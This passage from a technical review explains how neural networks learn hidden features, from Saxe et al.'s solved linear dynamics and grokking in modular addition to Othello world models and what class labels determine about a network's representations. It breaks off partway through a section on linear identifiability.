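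They tested the formula on a target equal to the square of one weighted sum z. The direction defined by the weights is hard to find because z and −z give the same target. No method can find it from fewer than 0.5 examples per input dimension. For one hidden unit with random starting weights and a GeLU nonlinearity (a smooth relative of the ReLU), the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per input dimension. For a unit whose activity rises on both sides of zero, as the target does, it is about 3.6. With 1,000 inputs, the best algorithm would need 500 examples, the GeLU unit about 6,000 and the second unit about 3,600. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and 60 runs at each setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted values.

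In the simulations with 5,000 inputs and 10 examples per input, the training loss fell early while the loss on new examples stayed high. The loss on new examples fell only after the unit turned towards the right direction, at about step 300. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. With 15 examples per input, the unit turned at about step 100. With 50 there was hardly any delay, and with 5, which is below the threshold, the unit never turned. Montanari and Wang's proof covers the curvature of the loss after a fixed number of steps. They hypothesize that this curvature governs the later part of training, which their simulations support but do not prove.

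Using a different kind of analysis, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) also found a sudden start to feature learning in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. They studied two-layer networks trained with added random noise and a constant pull of the weights towards zero, which makes the final distribution of the weights easier to calculate. The targets were products of a few inputs. The hidden units stayed unaligned with the target until the number of examples passed a critical value, at which point some of them aligned abruptly. In a network with 512 ReLUs, most units remained unspecialised even then, while a few became strongly tuned to the inputs that determined the target.

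Göring and colleagues explain this by a self-reinforcing process. All hidden units receive their corrections from the same output error, but some start slightly better aligned with the target. These units receive larger corrections, which improve their alignment further. As they reduce the output error, they also weaken the corrections to the other units, and the pull towards zero then keeps those units small. When the researchers averaged out this interaction, their theory still predicted the onset of feature learning but greatly underestimated how fast the network improved afterwards. When they added a form of it back, the predictions agreed with the trained networks. However, they infer this process, which takes place during training, largely from the final weights.

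### Which features come first

If the targets depend on several features, a network could learn them all at once or one after another. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out which happens in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights can, but it learns differently.

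They assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance. The correlations between inputs and targets are then the only statistics that affect training. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is in the data.

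Let p be the strength with which the network connects a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and q the strength with which it connects the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network's version of the link has strength a = pq, which should grow to s. By the rules of backpropagation, the correction to p is the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by q, and the correction to q is the same error multiplied by p:

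τ dp/dt = q(s − a)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

The constant τ is one divided by the learning rate and sets the unit of time. Since a is the product of p and q, its own rate of change follows from the product rule:

τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)

The difference p² − q² never changes during training, so if both strengths start small, they stay nearly equal. Setting p = q gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

In a network with a single layer of weights, the strength b of the link simply obeys τ db/dt = s − b.

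The extra factor a makes all the difference. While both layers are weak, the error hardly gets through to either of them, because each layer's correction is multiplied by the other layer's strength. As the link grows, the corrections grow with it, until the remaining error becomes small and growth levels off. The time until a mode is half learned, starting from a₀, is

t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

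A mode that starts at a strength of 0.001 is half learned at 1.33τ if s = 3 and at 3.45τ if s = 1. A single layer that starts from zero learns half of each mode by 0.69τ, because in a single layer s affects the final strength but not the time taken to reach half of it. The table shows the percentage of each mode that the networks have learned.

| Time (in units of τ) | Hidden layer, s = 3 | Hidden layer, s = 1 | Single layer, either mode |
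|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 98 | 5 | 86 |
| 3 | 100 | 29 | 95 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 99 |

At time 2, the network with a hidden layer has almost fully learned the strong mode and hardly any of the weak one, while the single-layer network has learned the same fraction of each. The hidden layer slows learning here, but it also makes the network learn the stronger features first. If training stops at time 2, the network with a hidden layer will have learned little besides the strongest regularity in the data.

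The modes separate more sharply when the starting weights are smaller. With a starting strength of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two modes reach the halfway point much closer together, at 0.56τ and 1.10τ. This fits theoretical findings on wide networks, where smaller starting weights push training further into the rich regime and, as Simon and colleagues describe, make a network more likely to learn one component of a task before the next.

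If the hidden layer has fewer units than the data has modes, gradient descent ends with only the strongest modes, as many as there are hidden units. The gradient also vanishes at other combinations of modes, but Saxe and colleagues note that these are all unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to move the network away from them.

The solution assumes starting weights chosen so that the modes do not interact. With random starting weights, the modes compete for hidden units at first, which delays learning somewhat. The formula was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights.

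### Broad categories before fine ones

A few years later, the same three researchers applied this theory to how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli asked why a network that learns only the properties of individual items would also learn broad distinctions first.

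The four items in their small example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs don't show which items are alike. The targets are the items' properties. The version here uses slightly more properties than theirs to keep the arithmetic simple. All four items grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

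The strongest mode contains what all four items have in common, with a singular value of √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants is next, at √3, or about 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose are each at 1. If each mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the network half-learns the common mode at 1.49τ, the animal–plant contrast at 2.15τ and the two fine contrasts at 3.45τ. It learns the broad distinction before the fine ones because more of the properties depend on it, and it does so without a training target for "animal".

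The theory also predicts that an item's hidden activity along a mode is √a times the item's position on that mode, apart from an arbitrary rotation that the targets do not determine. Items therefore move apart in the hidden layer only as the network learns the modes that distinguish them. At 2.5τ, the canary's representation is 2.4 times as far from the oak's as from the salmon's, so a probe would detect "animal" more easily than "canary". By the end of training, the ratio is about 1.2.

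In between, the network makes errors that are not in its training targets. At 2.5τ, its output for "can fly" is 0.51 for the canary and 0.38 for the salmon, because it has learned to associate flying with animals but has barely begun to distinguish between them. The salmon's value later drops to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to the false beliefs that children can hold firmly while their knowledge seems not to change.

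The order of learning depends on the statistics of the targets as much as on the network's depth. If the targets had included many more properties that distinguish canaries from salmon and none that distinguish animals from plants, the finer distinction would have had the larger singular value and the network would have learned it first. The theory therefore explains why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones only where the broad distinctions account for more of the targets. Saxe and colleagues build in this condition by assuming hierarchical data.

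We can also check the neural feature ansatz against the solved network. Once the network has learned two modes with s = 3 and s = 1, the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ has strengths 3 and 1 along the two input patterns, while the average gradient outer product has strengths 9 and 1. The ansatz predicts the directions and their ranking exactly here, but not their relative strengths.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

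The best direct evidence comes from simulations. Saxe and colleagues compare their solution for a linear network with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The nonlinear network's hidden representations separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items, much as in the linear network. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with a smooth nonlinearity on 32 items whose properties followed a five-level family tree. The strengths of its modes rose in the predicted order and roughly along the predicted curves, but the researchers warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

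One reason for the warning is that some tasks have no linear modes at all. In the exclusive-or problem, neither input correlates with the target, so every singular value is zero and the linear theory predicts that nothing will happen. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive a replacement for nonlinear networks with very small starting weights. Early in training, besides any linear correlation with the targets, each hidden unit's growth depends on the matrix

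C = average over examples of y z zᵀ

where y is the target, shifted so that its average is zero, and z is the representation in the layer below. The entries of C measure how the product of two activities correlates with the target. The weights grow exponentially along the eigenvectors of this matrix (the directions that it only stretches or flips), and they grow faster where the eigenvalue is larger in size. As in the linear theory, the strongest statistical links come first, but they can now involve pairs of activities.

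For exclusive-or, one can calculate in advance which features the targets will produce in a hidden layer. Let both inputs and the target be −1 or 1. The diagonal entries of C are then 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two inputs, with eigenvalues −1 and 1. A hidden unit comes to respond to one or the other, depending on its random starting weights. The sum is zero whenever the inputs differ, and the difference is zero whenever they agree, so after a nonlinearity the output unit can solve the task easily.

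Dandi and colleagues argue that in a deep network, the next layer repeats the search on the new representation. A relation too complicated to detect in the raw inputs may be simple in terms of the features the first layer has built. To test the mechanism on real images, they turned it into a procedure that selects features layer by layer without backpropagation. On photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, the procedure matched the early performance of networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent, and it did better than those networks with little data and few training steps.

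This is evidence that the mechanism can find useful features, but not that ordinary training finds the same ones throughout. The derivation covers only a short time at the start of training, and it requires each layer's starting weights to be much smaller than those of the layer below. Outside those conditions, Dandi and colleagues offer the mechanism as a hypothesis. It cannot explain all feature learning. If each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the product of four inputs has no correlation with any single input or any pair, so C averages to zero and the mechanism has nothing to select. Yet Göring and colleagues report networks that picked out the four relevant inputs of such a target after enough noisy training.

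Other theories stay closer to the linear solution. A ReLU network is linear on any group of inputs that switch on the same units, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) calculates how such networks learn by treating them as combinations of linear modules. According to Simon and colleagues, each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what happens, and nobody has yet found a framework to unite them. Researchers still have to measure, rather than derive, the order in which features appear in a deep network with ordinary starting weights and natural data.

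Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and found that rich training can follow lazy training in the same run. The output weights start out random, so the error signals they pass down to the hidden layer are mostly noise. The output layer then learns to fit the targets using the random hidden features, which makes its weights depend on the targets. The hidden units receive error signals with useful structure only after this happens.

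Each hidden unit then learns on its own for a while. Tian proves that under his assumptions its weights climb towards a maximum of

E(w) = ½ |Yᵀσ(Xw)|²

where X holds the inputs, Y the centred targets, w the unit's incoming weights and σ the nonlinearity. E is large when the unit's activity correlates strongly with the targets. If σ is linear, E has a single maximum, and all the units head for the same feature. With a nonlinearity there can be many separate maxima, so units with different starting weights can learn different features. For addition modulo an odd number, such as hours on a clock with 71 positions, and with a nonlinearity that squares its input, he proves that every maximum is a wave of a single frequency. Later the units begin to affect one another. Those with similar activities push each other apart, and the error signal shifts towards features that are still missing.

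The last of these stages happens only if some error remains after the output layer has fitted the training examples. Tian trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 40 per cent of the 5,041 possible sums. With weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights slightly towards zero, the network first memorised the examples and later learned features that gave correct answers to sums it had not seen. Without weight decay, it only memorised the examples. Weight decay keeps the output layer from fitting the targets perfectly, and the small remaining error continues to train the hidden layer. In the analysis, this leftover signal shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider and vanishes at infinite width, where the network stays lazy throughout training.

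## Internal structure found after training

Researchers can so far derive features from theory only for simple networks, so much of the evidence about hidden layers comes from examining trained networks. They usually pick tasks whose targets follow a known rule, such as a symmetry, an arithmetic operation or the rules of a board game, because they may then recognise parts of that rule if they appear in the hidden layer.

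### Mirror symmetry

In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The target was 1 for the eight symmetrical patterns, such as 101101, and 0 for the other 56. A single input is no evidence either way, so the network needs hidden units, and it had two. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 patterns. The first hidden unit ended with these weights from the six inputs:

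14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The second hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image input positions cancel, so a symmetrical pattern gives both units a total of zero from the inputs. Their negative biases keep them off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The pattern 101100 gives the first unit 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 14.2 and the second about −14.2, so the first unit comes on and suppresses the output.

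The six weights in the trained network come in three sizes, in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of binary digits. The eight possible patterns on the left half therefore produce eight different sums, and only a pattern's mirror image on the right half can cancel its sum. If the weights kept their signs but were all the same size, the asymmetrical pattern 100100 would also add up to zero.

Other ratios, such as 1:3:5, would also produce eight different sums, but 1:2:4 spaces them evenly. For a given total size of weights, this keeps the non-symmetrical pattern with the sum closest to zero as far from zero as possible. A pattern with a sum near zero would hardly switch on either hidden unit, leaving an error at the output, so the error signal probably favoured even spacing.

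The network has so few weights that anyone can check the solution by hand. Training used all 64 patterns, so the experiment does not test new inputs. The researchers also chose to give the network only two hidden units. With eight, it could have stored a list of the symmetrical patterns, using one unit for each.

### Family trees

The same paper describes a network that learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and family trees of the same shape. Each fact linked one person to another through one of 12 relationships, and the network had to produce the second person from the first person and the relationship. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, it had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit and a separate output unit. Hinton points out that this coding makes all pairs of people equally similar,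 so it gives no information about who is related to whom.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, and it then answered the other four correctly. The 24 input units for people fed into six hidden units, and the weights on these connections show what each hidden unit responds to. One unit separated English people from Italian people, another distinguished three generations, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most units besides the first did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had very similar representations.

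These features explain how the network could answer questions it had not seen. A few regularities, each connecting features of the first person and the relationship to features of the second, cover much of the information in the trees. Hinton's examples are that anyone middle-aged has an old father and that Italians have Italian fathers. What the network learned about one family also helped it with the other.

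The network's design produced some of this structure. Hinton explains that the six-unit layer was a deliberate bottleneck, meant to force the network to represent people by patterns over several units. This made people share units, but six on-off units can form 64 patterns, more than enough to give 24 people arbitrary codes, so the bottleneck did not determine that the sharing would follow generation or nationality.

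The researchers also used weight decay, reducing every weight by 0.2% after each change, to make the weights easier to interpret. With decay, a weight stays large only if the corrections from the error keep counteracting it. Decay may also have made the features tidier, but the 1986 paper reports no run without it. The test was also small, with only four facts. The evidence for the features comes from inspecting weights, and nobody switched the nationality unit to see whether the answers moved from one family to the other.

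### Addition on a circle

Researchers have intervened in this way on networks that learn modular addition, the clock arithmetic that Tian analysed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. A transformer turns each input item into a list of numbers called an embedding. It has ordinary hidden layers as well as attention layers, which combine information from different positions in proportions that depend on the input.

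The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number had its own input unit and each answer its own output unit, so the encoding did not show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network soon memorised its training examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the other sums correctly.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how it did so. The embedding places each number a at a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. The next layers combine the two points by the standard formulas for adding angles:

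cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock. To add 10 and 5 with k = 1, we place 10 at 300° and 5 at 150°. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), and the formulas combine them into (0, 1), the point at 90°, which is the position of 3.

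With one frequency, however, the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, not far below 1. With 113 positions, the neighbours would score more than 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. On the 12-hour clock, a second frequency of 5 already makes the right answer stand out:

| Possible answer to 10 + 5 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
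| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five frequencies. In 433 of its 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activity. To check that the network relied on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, whereas removing nearly everything else lowered it by 70%. They identified ten directions in the hidden layer, two for each frequency. The loss halved when they kept only these directions and rose to 5.27 when they removed these directions instead, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

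The waves began to form long before the network could answer new sums. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 sweeps, the five frequencies became steadily more useful while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, the network only memorised the training sums, as in Tian's experiment. The training sums alone did not determine which solution the network learned, because memorising them also fits them perfectly.

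### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute about sameness

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks could add by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. They called this method the Pizza and the one just described the Clock. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum (modulo the size of the clock) have averages on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 both give 3, and both averages lie at an angle of 225°.

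This method fails for opposite points because they always average to the centre. For example, 9 and 3 have the same average as 10 and 4, although their sums modulo 12 are 0 and 2. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, where some numbers are nearly opposite but none are exactly so. When they reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, which have different near-opposite pairs, it got 91.4% right.

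The method a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply values from its two inputs, which an attention layer can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that kept different amounts of the attention layer's normal behaviour, and the learned method changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as that amount increased. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

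Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 3. In this account, each hidden unit responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and combining groups from different frequencies leaves only the right answer.

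In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one classified as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. In both, the total inputs to all the hidden units that shared a frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, the shape expected of a Pizza. The researchers found the same similarity across hundreds of new networks and concluded that the Clock, as previously described, does not occur naturally in practice.

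The mathematical argument assumes that each first-layer unit responds to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Networks that arrange numbers along lines may not satisfy that assumption, so the argument doesn't show that every network solves the task the same way.

Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a computation. All three groups found waves with a few frequencies, but they differ over how the network combines them. Even on the newer account, the shape of the representation depends on the architecture. Networks that add the two embeddings together form a disc, whereas a network that receives them side by side forms a doughnut-shaped surface. McCracken and colleagues also report that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes use every available frequency, which would be 29 for addition modulo 59, whereas those with trainable embeddings or more layers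 use far fewer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic waves, combined by the same trigonometric formulas, in an image generator trained on a version of the task whose answers are pictures. That such different models develop waves suggests that the waves come from the structure of addition on a circle. Tian's theorem about single-frequency features also supports this explanation.

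### The Othello board

In modular addition, the input contains everything the network needs for an answer, but in the game Othello, the network has to reconstruct a board position that changes with every move. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The next legal moves therefore depend on the current colour of each disc, which a list of moves does not directly show.

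Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They gave each of the 60 playable squares its own "word" but never showed the network the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

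After the network was trained on random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from a new training set, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white from the network's hidden activities. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights. The table shows the lowest error rate across layers. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

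| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training must have made the board much easier to read from the activities, since the same probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the random network. That error rate also makes it unlikely that the probe, which has its own hidden layer, worked out the board by itself from whatever information about the moves survives in the activities. The result was weaker for championship games, but that training set was smaller and also contained strategic play, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

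To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activities until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the change. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and concluded that the board representation plays a causal role in those predictions.

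The linear probes had failed because researchers had trained them to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, which a linear probe can read easily. Converting this to black or white also requires knowing whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so no linear probe can solve it. Adding vectors along the "mine" and "yours" directions to the network's activations was enough to control its moves.

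The relative code fits the targets well because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours". It is also evidence that the first researchers did not simply read their own expectations into the network, since they had looked for black and white and the simpler code used categories they had not labelled.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They report that the models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on an unsupervised test, and that board features were very similar across models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the mechanism as a two-step process in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. It also describes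 evidence that a transformer with only one layer and one attention head can form a linear board representation.

In a board game, the board position is unusually useful for a network to represent, because it contains everything from the past moves that affects which moves are legal next. Training a network to predict other targets does not necessarily lead it to represent the process that produces them. For example, a network can predict orbits accurately without learning the law that governs them.

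### Addition in a large language model

All of these networks were trained on one narrow task, which might make tidy structure more likely. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, learned from general text, of which arithmetic is a small part. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a paper on what it means for a model to understand something, describes a study of Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues.

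The paper reports that the model uses the same 28 hidden units in layer 18 for several kinds of addition. These units contribute to plain sums and to questions such as which month comes six months after August or which day comes five days after Wednesday. The paper describes the mechanism as decimal, whereas the circles in the small networks fit one particular modulus.

No training target specified that months and numbers should share a mechanism. However, the model's training text included sums, calendars and many explanations of how to add. These explanations may describe how a person should add, but they do not specify which hidden units should do the addition or whether months should use the same ones. The case is therefore better evidence of unplanned sharing within the network than of a rule discovered without help.

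### How much the experimenters put in

Experimenters choose the examples, the form of the targets, the layers and the constraints on the weights. They also choose which runs to examine and which features to look for. If a structure appears only under certain choices, and experimenters settle on those choices because they produce it, then finding it is weak evidence of what learning from known outcomes produces in general.

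Neuroscientists have argued about this problem in models of grid cells. These nerve cells fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Several groups trained networks to track an animal's position from its movements and found hidden units with similar patterns. They took this as a sign that grid cells arise naturally from the task.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained a large number of such networks with different settings. Many learned to track position without developing grid-like units. Whether these units developed depended on particular choices, especially how the targets encoded position. Some networks had as targets the activities of simulated "place cells", each of which responds to one location, instead of coordinates. For these networks, the shape of the place cells' responses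 strongly affected whether grid-like units developed.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that earlier theory had already predicted which settings would produce grid cells and which would not. This answers the charge that the result is an accident, but it does not show that the task alone produces grid cells, because in the theory they also depend heavily on the form of the targets.

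This part of the objection applies less to the other cases. The family-tree, modular-addition and Othello networks all used a separate unit or word for each person, number or square, so the inputs and targets contained no similarities for the hidden layer to copy. The trained networks also handled examples left out of training, which an imposed but irrelevant structure would not explain.

The objection is stronger when applied to the constraints on the network. With only two hidden units, a network could not store a list of symmetrical patterns. A bottleneck made the family-tree network represent different people with shared units, and weight decay was necessary for the transformer to go beyond memorising sums. Each constraint made it harder to store the examples one by one, without specifying what to store instead. The stored information corresponded to regularities in the targets: mirror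 pairs, generations, positions on a circle, and discs on a board. Known outcomes and general constraints were therefore enough to produce specific structure that nobody had built into the hidden layer.

The error signals did not fix the exact form of the internal structure, since networks with the same outputs can differ inside. These cases are also not a fair sample of trained networks. Researchers knew what to look for in the small tasks because somebody had written down the rule behind the targets in each one. Photographs and ordinary text have no such rule to compare with the hidden layer. Even a network trained on simple addition can contain structure that its investigators do not immediately recognise, as the lines and curves that Zhong and colleagues found show.

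## What the labels determine about the hidden layer

Networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, so the outputs don't fully determine the hidden layer. To find out what they do determine, suppose we know a network's predictor, meaning its output for every possible input. This is more than any set of labels provides, because many predictors fit the same training examples. Which properties of the encoder could we deduce from the predictor?

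### Encoders that share a predictor

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines a fiber as the set of all pairs of encoder and head that the network might contain and that produce the same predictor. The predictor determines a property of the encoder exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If the property differs between two pairs, we cannot tell which of them the network contains from the outputs, or from the loss, which depends only on the outputs and the targets.

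There is a simple way to construct two such pairs. Start with any encoder h and head g, and choose some other quantity q(x) that one can compute from the input. The new encoder passes on both h(x) and q(x), and the new head ignores the second:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x))  and  g′(u, v) = g(u)

The predictor is unchanged, since g′(h′(x)) = g(h(x)) for every input.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of birds, and the network should output 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Network A has one hidden unit, which is active for waterbirds, and its head copies that unit's value to the output. Network B also has a second hidden unit, which is active when the background is water, but its weight to the output is zero.

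| Bird | Background | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Landbird | Water | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird | Land | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a probe for the background is 50% accurate on network A and 100% accurate on network B. Changing the background changes B's representation but not A's. The predictor therefore does not determine whether the hidden layer encodes the background, whether it stays the same when the background changes, or how many dimensions it has.

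Because the predictor gives different outputs for waterbirds and landbirds, its hidden layer must distinguish them. The head receives only the hidden activities, so two inputs that lead to different outputs must have different hidden representations. The hidden layer must retain enough information to produce the outputs, but it can also retain more.

The possible encoders and heads also affect what we can infer about the hidden layer from the predictor. If the head had to give a different output for every different representation, any change in the hidden layer would change the output. An output that never changed with the background would then prove that the representation never did, which would rule out network B. But an ordinary head that computes the probability of one of two classes from 512 hidden units uses a single weighted sum of their activities, so the representation can change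 in 511 independent directions without affecting the output.

The criterion nearly restates what "determine" means, and Sevetlidis presents it as an instance of a general principle in statistics. It also does not show that training would ever produce network B. The starting weights, weight decay and other details of training help select one pair from the fiber. For instance, rich training from small weights mostly builds features that affect the output. But anyone who concludes from this that a hidden layer has discarded the background is relying on the training procedure as well as the labels.

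Sevetlidis also applied the construction to image classifiers. He used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and appended each picture's style to the representation. The accuracy of a probe for style rose from 94.9% to 100%, and the classifier's predictions stayed the same. The construction guaranteed both results, but the initial 94.9% means that the unmodified hidden layer already encoded style almost perfectly, although the class labels do not include it.

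### Similar accuracy with different representations

A less artificial comparison uses Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set of 4,795 images, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers usually report overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately.

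Sevetlidis trained a convolutional network on this task in five ways, with ten runs of each. All runs started from weights that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Besides ordinary training, he tried:

- a bottleneck, which sends the representation through a narrow layer;
- a variational bottleneck, which adds noise and penalises information about the input;
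- an invariance penalty on differences between the representations of altered versions of one image;
- contrastive training, which pulls representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

For each of these four methods, he chose the settings whose accuracy and loss on a separate validation set were closest to those of ordinary training.

| Training | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy for background | Effective rank |
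|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

The test accuracies are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but the effective rank ranges from about 36 to less than 2. The ordinary networks used dozens of directions for a task with two classes, while the bottleneck networks were about as accurate with roughly two. Both bottlenecks made the background harder to decode, but they were no more reliable than ordinary training on unusual combinations, as measured by worst-group accuracy. This comparison is uncertain because worst-group accuracy varied by 8 to 12 points (one standard deviation) between runs of the same method.

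The table shows that one cannot infer even the approximate number of dimensions in a network's representation from its accuracy. Unlike networks A and B, these networks do not share a predictor, so they make about the same number of mistakes but not necessarily on the same images. The five methods minimise different quantities, so the table does not measure how much representations vary under ordinary training alone.

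### Theorems in which labels recover hidden variables

Other researchers have proved that training on labels alone can recover the variables behind the data, at least up to a linear map. Such a map replaces each variable with a weighted sum of the variables. A linear probe can undo this if the map loses no information. These theorems seem to contradict the fiber criterion.

They all concern networks whose head computes one weighted sum of the hidden activities for each class. It then turns these sums into probabilities by the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the class's sum. If wₐ and w_b are the weights of two classes, then

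ln(probability of a / probability of b) = (wₐ − w_b) · h(x)

The logarithm of the ratio is thus a weighted sum of the hidden activities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma used this equation in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) to compare two networks whose output probabilities match on every input.

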